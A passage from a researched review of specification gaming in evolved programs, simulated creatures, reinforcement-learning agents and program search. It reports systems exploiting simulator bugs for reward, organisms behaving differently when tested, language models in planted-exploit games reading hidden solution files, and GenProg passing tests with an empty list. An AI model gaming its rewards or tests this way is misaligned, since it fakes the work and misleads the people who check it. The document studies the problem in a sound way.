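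In another version, a program that took more steps to solve its task became less likely to meet a partner. Some programs evolved to distinguish the test from an encounter with a partner and to take a shorter path through their code during the test. Cicala and colleagues present this as efficient use of energy. Ofria's organisms in Avida also behaved differently when tested, but they defeated the purpose of the test, whereas these programs still had to give correct answers.

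### A language in which no replicators appeared

SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. In principle, this is enough to compute anything other languages can. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it is 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator. When they put a hand-written replicator into either soup, its descendants often took over quickly, but when they started with only random bytes, both soups remained almost completely random after billions of executions.

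They think that the shortest possible replicator in SUBLEQ is too long to arise by chance, though they expect other factors to matter too. Some arithmetic supports them. Knierim and her colleagues found one BFF replicator in 29 million uniformly random programs, which makes replicators about as rare as one particular sequence of three bytes. One particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. Many other sequences would presumably also work, but even if they made the odds trillions of times better, a replicator would still be extremely unlikely to appear.

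SUBLEQ also lacks a copy instruction. A program has to combine several subtractions to copy a value, so SUBLEQ probably has no equivalent of Forth's one-byte replicator from which a longer one could evolve. The researchers observed no process in these soups that made some strings more common than others. In BFF, by contrast, even a program that accidentally copies a few bytes changes the mixture from which later programs arise.

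### Core War programs written by a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) returned to Core War but kept the contest. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated the programs, and each new program had to defeat its predecessors. At every time step, the programs still running shared a fixed number of points. The best programs tended to split into many threads, which is a sound strategy under the rules because an opponent has to stop every thread to win.

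The researchers also had to modify their simulator to handle "edge cases exploited by LLMs", such as exponential growth that produced astronomically large integers. The simulator is written in Python, where whole numbers can have any number of digits. A program that starts with 2 and squares the result 40 times would produce a number with more than a trillion binary digits, too large for an ordinary computer to store. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether such programs won battles this way or only stalled the simulator, so it is unclear whether selection favoured them.

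Unlike random mutation, the language model had a description of the machine and its full instruction set. It still produced programs that the simulator couldn't handle, perhaps because the description explained what multiplication does but not how large a number the software could store.

### Exploits without intended rules

A behaviour is harder to call an exploit when the designers had few intentions for it to violate. In Ray's system, 72etq received more processor time than his description of the allocation rule implied. In the soups of *Computational Life*, the researchers hoped that some programs would copy themselves but had not decided how they should do it. A Z80 program that writes into its partner by saving a register therefore breaks no rule, and the researchers have nothing to repair.

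Such a program still gains offspring from an implementation quirk, because whoever placed the stack pointer at the end of memory did not do it to help programs reproduce. Almost every replicator in these worlds is an exploit in that sense, since it reproduces by relying on how somebody wrote the software. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts self-replicating programs with the replicators that John von Neumann and Christopher Langton designed for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow a simple local rule. The machinery that builds the copy is part of those replicators' own structure. An LDIR replicator leaves most of this work to the processor, and Forth's one-byte replicator leaves all of it to the interpreter.

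Researchers can still test how much a replicator depends on a particular detail by changing that detail, without knowing what the designers intended. The palindrome would not survive in a memory with hard edges, while the Z80 populations recovered from the loss of LDIR.

The designers did want interesting replicators, though. Rasmussen and his colleagues defined a measure of complexity that multiplies the number of interacting instructions by the number of different kinds minus one, and then by their resistance to mutation. A single move instruction that copies itself round the ring scores zero, however successful it is. *Computational Life* also describes earlier experiments by Walter Fontana, in which functions acted on one another and whole populations often turned into the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Some of those experiments banned the identity function, much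 as a programmer would fix a bug, although the problem was that the result was uninteresting.

Programs can meet a definition of a replicator in ways that researchers did not intend. Knierim and her colleagues describe a program that consists almost entirely of the values 128 and 130 in alternation, with a four-byte copying routine near the start. Each run shifts the program by two places. The alternating pattern looks the same after this shift, so 56 of the 64 bytes still match after five generations, above the threshold of 48. But the copying routine also shifts, and it is eventually destroyed when it wraps round to the front.

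## Simulated creatures that drew energy from errors in the physics

Simulators approximate continuous motion in separate time steps, which introduces errors that are usually small. Some evolved creatures have used these errors as a source of energy. The best-known examples are the swimmers among Karl Sims's block creatures.

### Swimmers that twitched

Sims simulated water by switching off gravity and adding drag to every moving surface. A neural network drove each creature's joints. Sims scored each creature on its swimming speed in a test of about ten simulated seconds. In a typical run, the best fifth of 300 creatures survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest.

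According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, the simplest way of computing motion in steps. It worked well for ordinary movements, but errors could accumulate when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Small parts may have suited this exploit because they can change direction faster. In Sims's published system, a joint's maximum force grew with the cross-section of the parts it connected, while their mass grew with their volume. Halving all of a creature's dimensions therefore leaves a quarter of the maximum force but an eighth of the mass, which doubles the force available per unit of mass.

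### How the Euler method adds energy

A weight on a frictionless spring illustrates the error, although it is not Sims's own model. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point and v its velocity. Let ω measure how fast it oscillates: the number of full swings per second, multiplied by 2π. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. With a time step of h, the explicit Euler method calculates both new values from the old ones:

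new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The weight's energy per unit of mass is ½v² + ½ω²x². If we insert the new values, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves:

new energy = (1 + (ωh)²) × old energy

On a real spring without friction, the energy would stay constant. Here it grows at every step, wherever the weight is and whichever way it is moving. These are the first two steps with ω = 20 per second and h = 0.01 seconds:

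| Step | Position (x) | Velocity (v) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 208 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −8 | 216.3 |

In the first step, the weight gains speed but does not move, because the method uses the velocity from the start of the step, which is zero. A real weight would have moved inward, and the spring would have lost as much energy as the weight gained.

The error is much larger for faster motions. A motion with ω = 2, which completes a swing about every three seconds, gains 0.04 per cent in energy per step, or about 4 per cent in a simulated second of 100 steps. A motion ten times as fast gains 4 per cent per step, so its energy grows about fiftyfold in a second (1.04<sup>100</sup> ≈ 50).

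In water, drag would absorb some of this energy. If it removed two-thirds of the weight's energy each second, the slow motion would die down, but the fast one would still grow about seventeenfold. A creature in such a simulator would therefore gain from the error only if it twitched fast enough.

Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the simulation. Halving the step to 0.005 seconds doubles the computation, and the fast motion's energy still grows about sevenfold per second. A remedy that takes less computation is to swap two lines of code, so that the program calculates the new velocity first and uses it to calculate the new position. In this example, the energy then stays within about 11 per cent of its starting value however long the simulation runs.

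Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. Selection can miss exploits that require many mutations, but a twitch needed few. Sims's neural networks could include oscillators, so a mutation only had to speed up an existing movement. Once a twitch was fast enough to gain energy, each further increase in speed would add more, so selection could improve it gradually.

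### Creatures that knocked themselves into the air

The fault in Sims's collision code let jumping creatures lift themselves by knocking two of their own corners together. In a real body, the two parts would push on each other with equal and opposite force, so the pushes would cancel and could not lift the body. An error that made one push larger than the other would throw the creature into the air, though Lehman and colleagues do not explain what the error was. In other runs, creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. This worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly.

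Such errors can occur in many parts of collision code. In Sims's published system, this code applied sudden impulses to fast collisions and spring forces to slow ones. It also trimmed the shapes of connected parts so that they could overlap at the joint without colliding.

Overlapping bodies can gain energy when a simulator pushes them apart. Sims's system limited this by trying to separate any overlapping parts before a test and discarding creatures whose parts still overlapped. During the test, it also shortened the time step whenever a collision would have let one body sink too far into another.

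In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about his project, Sims (1994) points viewers to a video of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways of cheating. Other researchers later repeated his work on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes one of these reimplementations and discusses deficiencies in the engines. A ready-made engine saves a great deal of work, but its users are less likely to know its quirks than if they had written it themselves.

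### Soft robots that sank into the ground

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to each body, using short steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for bodies with few. Lehman and colleagues recount that robots with only a few cells evolved.

When the simulator used long time steps, a robot's lowest cells could pass into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. At the next step, the simulator detected the cells below the surface and pushed them up. The push added energy that did not come from the robot, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

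The energy a cell can gain when it hits the ground grows with the square of the simulator's time step, h. Suppose that the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, and that a cell of mass m is just touching the surface as it moves down at speed v. The simulator finds no overlap and applies no force, so one step later the cell is at a depth of vh with its speed unchanged. The ground now pushes up as if the cell had compressed a spring and stored an energy of ½k(vh)², although the cell has done no work to get there. Relative to the cell's original energy of ½mv², the gain is kh²/m. For a weight on a spring, k/m equals ω², so the gain is (ωh)², the same as in the Euler example.

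A hard surface acts like a very stiff spring, so the gain can be large. If ω is 200 per second, a step of 0.001 seconds adds 4 per cent to the cell's energy and a step of 0.005 seconds doubles it. These numbers are illustrative, and Cheney's simulator may have used a different force.

Cheney and his colleagues made three repairs:

- They increased damping when a robot touched the ground, which removed more of the energy of the rebound.
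- They raised the minimum size of a robot, so that evolution could no longer reach the smallest bodies.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less far into the ground.

Only the last repair dealt with the cause. The simulator had set how finely it computed the motion from the number of cells, which was too coarse for small robots that hit the ground hard. Sims's system avoided this weakness because it responded to the depth of the overlap itself. In Cheney's simulator, as in Tierra, the genome controlled something the designers had treated as a technical setting. Tierra's 72etq gained processor time through the size of its memory block, and the soft robots got a less accurate simulation through the size of their bodies.

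Such repairs do not always succeed. William Punch worked with physicists to search for very low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy formula that the physicists had checked carefully. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the formula to prevent this, but the search then found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A formula for the forces between atoms may be accurate at every distance found in nature and still give absurd values at other distances, and a search for the lowest energy will favour those values.

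### Aircraft brakes that broke the calculation

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program controls the brakes on two drums of tape attached to the cable. The program ran once for every 10 metres of cable and calculated the brake pressure for the next 10 metres from measurements such as the length already unrolled and the speed of the drum (Feldt 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*).

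The programs had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. Stopping from the highest speed takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, and the limit for the pilot's safety was 2.8 g. A simulator computed the motion in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. Programs received penalties for letting the aircraft run too far and for putting too much force on the cable, the hook or the pilot. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

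According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, although Feldt had expected a long search. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator.

The accounts differ over what was wrong. Lehman and colleagues write that the programs created a force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes came out as zero. A force of zero puts no strain on the aircraft or its pilot, so the program received a perfect score. But Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, writes that at a particular point in the simulation the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value for undefined results, which the simulator did not handle correctly.

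Feldt's own account is probably more accurate on this detail. He wrote it about five years after the experiment, while the later paper, which he co-authored, appeared after two decades. His account also fits the software better, because the simulator ran in Java, where a decimal number that grows too large becomes "infinity" and does not return to zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number, so both accounts could describe parts of the same failure.

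Not-a-number would also explain the perfect scores. In Java, it is never greater than any number. A simulator that checked whether the force on the cable was greater than 360 kilonewtons, the limit in Feldt's experiment, would therefore find no violation. Feldt does not say that the scoring worked this way, but programmers commonly write such checks like this.

The exploit was so effective that the whole population soon used it, which made it easy to find. Feldt traced the simulation of one program and saw the fault. He repaired it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. In his published results, the best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 tests and the average program failed about 1,300, which suggests that the real task was hard.

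### From an accidental bug to software testing

Feldt then began deliberately using evolution to examine software and its requirements. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he analysed 400 evolved braking programs to see which combinations of aircraft mass and speed most of them failed to handle. Light, fast aircraft were difficult because the programs tended to brake them too hard. Some programs were gentler on the pilot but more likely to let the aircraft overrun, and others did the opposite. Feldt proposed showing such conflicts to clients before anyone wrote the final software.

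None of the 400 programs overloaded the cable, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper one might be enough. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which ignored oscillations caused by the tape stretching. These could raise the peak force on a real cable. A fault like the one he had already repaired would also make an overloaded cable look safe.

By 2002 Feldt had built a prototype called WiseR, which evolved tests for software instead of solutions to a problem. It searched for tests that differed from those it already had. In the full design, the developer would see each test with the software's response and decide whether the response was correct.

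Rewarding new kinds of tests removes a bias in the original experiment, where selection favoured programs that triggered a fault only if the fault improved their braking scores. If another fault had made good braking look dangerous, selection would have removed the programs that triggered it, and Feldt might never have noticed. Both approaches still need a person to recognise that a result is wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's papers were later considered important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies such searches to problems like finding bugs.

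### Free births in PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, built a simulated world in which organisms exploited an omission in the energy rules rather than an error in computing motion. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world whose organisms see, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of neural networks. Each activity uses energy, as does the neural network itself. The organisms regain energy by eating food, which grows in the world and also appears where an organism has died.

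Once a PolyWorld population can maintain its numbers by breeding, survival alone decides which organisms reproduce. Writers often describe the whole system this way, but before that point the software can use a fitness function that rewards organisms for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. If the population falls too low, the software can combine the genes of high-scoring organisms to make new ones. Some populations never needed this help, while others never became self-sustaining.

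Populations that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals" were most common in early versions, when parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring. Their members stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. In a common retelling, parents lived by eating their young because giving birth took none of their energy.

Yaeger's paper supports only part of that story. He says these organisms exploited "an essentially free energy source", but he found that the main benefit of their behaviour was a ready supply of mates. To test this, he removed all the food that organisms normally left when they died. Indolent cannibals still evolved, although they could no longer gain anything by eating each other.

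Both findings make sense if births that took no energy from the parents mattered mainly because they allowed frequent mating. Parents surrounded by potential mates could keep producing offspring without running down their reserves, whether or not they ate any of their young. Yaeger does not state this explanation. His test shows that the creatures did not need to eat the dead for the behaviour to evolve, but doing so may still have helped in runs where the food remained.

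Suppose two parents have 200 units of energy each and their offspring starts with 100. If the parents give up none of their own energy, the total rises from 400 to 500. If each parent gives a quarter of its energy, the offspring still receives 100 but the total remains 400. Yaeger changed the rules so that the offspring's energy came from its parents, and let a gene determine the fraction that each parent gave. Afterwards, indolent cannibals appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect.

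In the early versions, the software gave energy to the newborn, as Yaeger intended, but did not take it from the parents. The free energy came from this omission in the code, not from a miscalculation, so greater numerical accuracy would not have removed it.

The published rules may have contained a similar gap. When an organism died, its remains held either the food energy it had stored or a minimum amount that the experimenter could set. If an organism had stored less than the minimum, its death would presumably have added energy to the world. Yaeger reports no population that exploited this.

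PolyWorld did have a way to detect such gaps, a graph of the food energy entering the world minus the food energy leaving it, divided by their sum. If 100 units entered and 150 left, the value would be −50/250, or −0.2. In a world that conserves energy, the value should approach zero in the long run, so a value that stays below zero indicates that organisms are getting energy from somewhere else.

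A physics simulator can do similar accounting by checking whether the change in a body's energy matches the work done by its joints minus the losses to drag and friction. This would have exposed the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots, but not Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking, because they used energy they really had. A not-a-number value could also pass a check that rejects only discrepancies above some limit, because comparing not-a-number with any limit returns false. It is safer to accept a result only if the discrepancy is below the limit, since the same false comparison then causes the simulator to reject the result.

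## Game-playing agents that found bugs in their environments

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers in it.

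These parts correspond roughly to those of the earlier cases:

| Reinforcement learning | Evolution with a fitness function | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulator | Virtual machine |
| Policy | Genome | Genome |
| Episode (one attempt at the task) | Trial | Lifetime |
| Total reward | Fitness score | Number of offspring |
| Adjustment of the policy | Selection and mutation | Selection and mutation |

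At the start of training, an agent acts more or less at random, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward. As in evolution, the outcome depends on what the environment's code actually does, so training can favour behaviour that exploits an implementation quirk nobody knew about.

Game-playing agents also differ from digital organisms. Somebody has to write the agent's reward, as with a fitness function, whereas Tierra has neither. Training therefore favours only quirks that affect the reward. The agent doesn't copy itself, so it has no direct counterpart to 72etq's trick of reserving extra memory for its offspring. Rewards can arrive during an episode, which lets the algorithm strengthen particular actions, while a fitness function usually gives one score for the whole trial. Most reinforcement-learning methods adjust a single policy, but evolution keeps a population,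 which can hold several solutions at once.

### Early cases: a distant move and a wall-climbing wiggle

Evolved game players found software faults long before the current wave of reinforcement learning. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

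The network could make such moves because its output units used an exponential function, so that they could cover a wide range of coordinates. Raising a unit's input from 5 to 12 raises its output from about 148 to about 163,000, so a modest mutation could send a move far across the board. An opponent that stored a board of 100,000 by 100,000 squares at one byte per square would need 10 gigabytes of memory. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a single move was enough to exhaust an opponent's memory.

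The distant moves were legal, and the fault was in the other players' programs. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory to handle them.

In *NERO*, a video game released in 2005, players trained teams of robots that evolved while the game was running, and could place walls for the robots to learn to walk around. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggling movement that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine used to build *NERO*. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

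### Q\*bert: an evolution strategy on a reinforcement-learning test

Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning because one algorithm can learn many of them from the screen and the score. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues applied an evolutionary method to these games. The method tried random variations of a network and used their scores to estimate how to change the network to raise its score. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter asked whether a much simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s could do as well.

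Their network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It received the last four processed screen images and chose a joystick action. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The software made 798 variants of the current network by adding small random amounts to all its numbers.
2. Each variant played one episode.
3. The software ranked the variants by score and kept the best 50.
4. It combined their changes in a weighted average and applied the result to the current network.

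The weight of the variant at rank i was proportional to log(50.5) − log(i). The best variant therefore contributed about 8 per cent of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. Because the weights depended only on rank, a variant that came first with a million points moved the network no further in that round than if it had won by a single point.

This method falls between the two fields. It has mutation, selection and up to 798 competing offspring, but after each round it merges the best of them into one network, so no separate lineages survive. Salimans's method is closer to reinforcement learning. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that it computes its adjustment the same way as REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, except that it uses ranks instead of raw scores.

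They trained each method three times on each of eight games. After the longer training time, the simple strategy did significantly better in nine of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in seven. On Q\*bert, in which a character jumps from cube to cube while enemies chase it, the simple strategy also found two unusual ways to score.

In the first exploit, the agent jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows and dies too. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain another, so it can repeat the cycle. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, describe a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The exploit would be the result of a coding error if the second account is right, whereas under the first, the rules worked as written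 and the designers set the reward for killing the enemy too high.

How much the experiment's settings mattered also depends on which account is right. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues let an episode continue after the agent lost a life, to allow strategies that spanned several lives. If the agent did lose a life by jumping, ending each episode at the first death would have made this exploit worthless.

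### The million-point bug

The second exploit began after the agent had completed the first level. The agent jumped between platforms seemingly at random, and the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly until the episode reached its time limit. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

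Only one of the three main training runs of the simple strategy found this bug. Its network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, while those from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. None of the three runs with Salimans's method found it, and the best averaged 12,775.

Even the successful network often failed to trigger the bug. It scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes, so its average score was far from its result in almost every game. If the low scores were below about 20,000 points, the other eight episodes must have averaged more than 900,000.

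The test episodes differed only in how long the agent waited at the start, which was a random number of steps up to 30. Most of the other networks trained on Q\*bert got exactly the same score in all 30 tests, so these delays usually made no difference. The bug may therefore depend on precise timing, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they don't know why it happens.

The comments from the game's creators are weaker evidence than they first appear. Lehman and colleagues write that even the original developers were unaware of the bug after decades of play, but add that those developers had worked on a different version. BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original. He said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but he did not know the Atari version's code and doubted that the arcade game would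 behave the same way. He was therefore unlikely to know about a bug that another programmer may have introduced when adapting the game.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the exploit as evidence that even a very basic evolution strategy can find new solutions, including bugs in a game. However, the score is almost meaningless as a measure of skill at the game.

### Hide-and-seek: an exploit that appeared after 380 million episodes

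*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers mostly at OpenAI, describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

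The training was ordinary reinforcement learning, with all agents sharing one policy. As each team improved, it changed the problem for the other, and six stages followed:

| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | At the beginning |
| 2 | Hiders build forts and lock the boxes | After about 25 million episodes |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million episodes later |
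| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 10 million episodes later |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to the fort | After 380 million episodes in total |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | In response to stage 5 |

Of these behaviours, only box surfing, the researchers' term for riding on boxes, relies directly on a quirk of the environment. A seeker takes a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box, grabs it and moves towards the fort with the box beneath it.

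An agent could move a box while standing on it because the environment applied a force directly to the agent's body, without pushing anything in the opposite direction, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. When the agent held the box, the same force moved both. A real person walks by pushing backward against the floor, so someone standing on a box would push it backward with their feet, cancelling the forward pull of their hands.

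The quirk therefore came from how the researchers had programmed movement, though other exploits involved the physics engine, MuJoCo. Applying the force only to agents standing on the ground would probably have removed the quirk.

The quirk existed from the first episode, but seekers had little use for it while they could carry a ramp to the fort. Box surfing became common only after the hiders had taken the ramps away. Competition can thus lead agents to use exploits that they would ignore in a fixed task, much as Tierra's parasites changed which hosts did well. Baker and his colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and if they had stopped training there, they would not have discovered that the movement rule allowed surfing.

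A graph of the reward would not necessarily have revealed box surfing. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill does not always change a team's reward, because the other team is learning too. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Box surfing appeared as a slight increase in box movement during the main part of the game.

### Ramps, runaways and repairs

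Three other surprises do not belong to the six stages. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists them from OpenAI's account of the project:

- Hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues add that they did this by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle and launched themselves upward.
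- Hiders took a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

The two ramp exploits used faults in the simulated physics. There is no record of when in training they appeared. Running away was possible because early versions of the world had no boundary, so it didn't require a fault. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders therefore always won, but Packt Hub describes the behaviour as rare. The researchers responded by adding walls and a penalty of 10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

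Baker and his colleagues, by contrast, kept box surfing as one of the six stages that support their main claim, that competition produces a long series of new strategies. In the paper's discussion, they also list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and call for research into environments without such unwanted behaviour. The two descriptions are compatible, but they affect how strongly the result supports the claim. Without box surfing, which is the fifth stage, the sequence might have ended at the fourth, since the sixth is only a defence against it.

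Locking the boxes was also an incomplete defence. Teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned this defence.

### Leaving the fight to another program

Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes as a sequel to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. The new collection is just as selective, so it can't show how common exploits are either, but 16 of the accounts are new and come from the researchers involved.

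One example comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on an environment for training teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. In the first experiments, rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game then handed the units to its built-in player, which was fairly good at fighting.

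The quirk arose in the interface between the researchers' software and the game. The reward was a reasonable measure of success in battle, and the built-in player worked properly. The researchers fixed the quirk by changing the interface so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

As in hide-and-seek, the exploit became obvious only when people looked at what the agents did. The rising reward was misleading here because it counted victories without recording which program had won them.

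### When the environment is itself a neural network

Running a game or physics simulator millions of times can be slow, so researchers sometimes train a neural network to imitate it and then train the agent inside the imitation. Any difference between the imitation and the original is an unintended, undocumented implementation quirk of the new environment.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. They used an evolution strategy to train the agent's small controller. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Such a policy scores well inside the network but fails in the real game, where fireballs don't vanish.

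*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a well-known failure and traces part of it to the way researchers usually train learned simulators, which is to minimise the error in predicting the next step, averaged over recorded behaviour. A simulator can do well on this measure and still be badly wrong in situations that are rare in the recordings. The paper instead treats training as a contest in which one side searches for the policy whose predicted and real results differ most, and the other corrects the simulator.

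*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports one such failure in learned simulators of a four-legged robot, which were rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately, but policies trained inside some of them fell over in all 80 test episodes with ordinary physics. Inside the learned simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall.

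The simulators learned from recordings that contained no falls. Even when given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases.

The audit calls this model exploitation, partly because the failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a working policy did. However, a policy that walks badly would stray from recordings of good walking even if training had not steered it towards the simulator's errors. An agent also has little chance to learn to avoid falls in a simulator that almost never predicts them. Some of the failures may therefore come from missing information rather than from an exploit like the one in the Doom case.

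### Searching for exploits and measuring them

Some researchers now use reinforcement learning to look for faults in games before players find them. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacker to score as often as possible, because a shot that nearly always succeeds may indicate a weakness in the goalkeeper. The attacker used some of a human player's controls, and the software limited how fast it could react.

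In 20 separate training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning found only two shots. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left side of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. Developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper's response to both shots before they could find anything else.

Fuchs and his colleagues therefore trained a series of agents. Once an agent had settled on a way of scoring, later agents earned no reward for the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same place. This produces something like the variety of an evolving population, although the agents train one after another. Training 10 agents took 14 hours on one computer, and training 30 took 48 hours.

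When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The match shows that the method can find faults that matter to developers, but not how many it misses. Agents also found ways to score without taking a shot, which at first caused a bug in the researchers' setup.

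Exploits are harder to measure across many environments, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. Their automatic detectors had a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent, so for every 100 real cases they would find about 82 and raise about 23 false alarms. But the six categories they looked for include badly chosen rewards and other kinds of exploitation, so these figures do not show how well the detectors find faults in environments.

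*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes games for language models with deliberately planted exploits, including hidden solution files and logical bugs. Models consistently won more often in games where they read a hidden solution. The logical bugs had mixed effects, because some were hard to turn into a win and models did not always understand how to use them. These results compare games in which a model triggered an exploit with games in which it did not, so other differences between the games may account for some of the effect.

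Planted faults can test whether an agent uses a known exploit, but they can't measure how many unknown ones an environment contains. The number of fixes made during training gives a rough idea. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a project with language-model agents in which developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run, although they had audited the environments before it began.

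## Program search: memory and timing faults in the test software

Program search looks for code that passes a set of tests. The search software produces many candidate programs, runs them, and builds new candidates from those that scored best. The candidates' environment is therefore the test software, including quirks such as how it stores the right answers, how it reuses memory and what its clock measures.

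### GenProg: an empty list, missing files and a program that slept

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty programs. A user supplies the program and a suite of tests, and variants that pass more tests have more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe three experiments in which GenProg passed the tests without repairing anything.

In the first case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers in the wrong order. The goal was badly stated, since the tests should also have checked that no numbers were missing.

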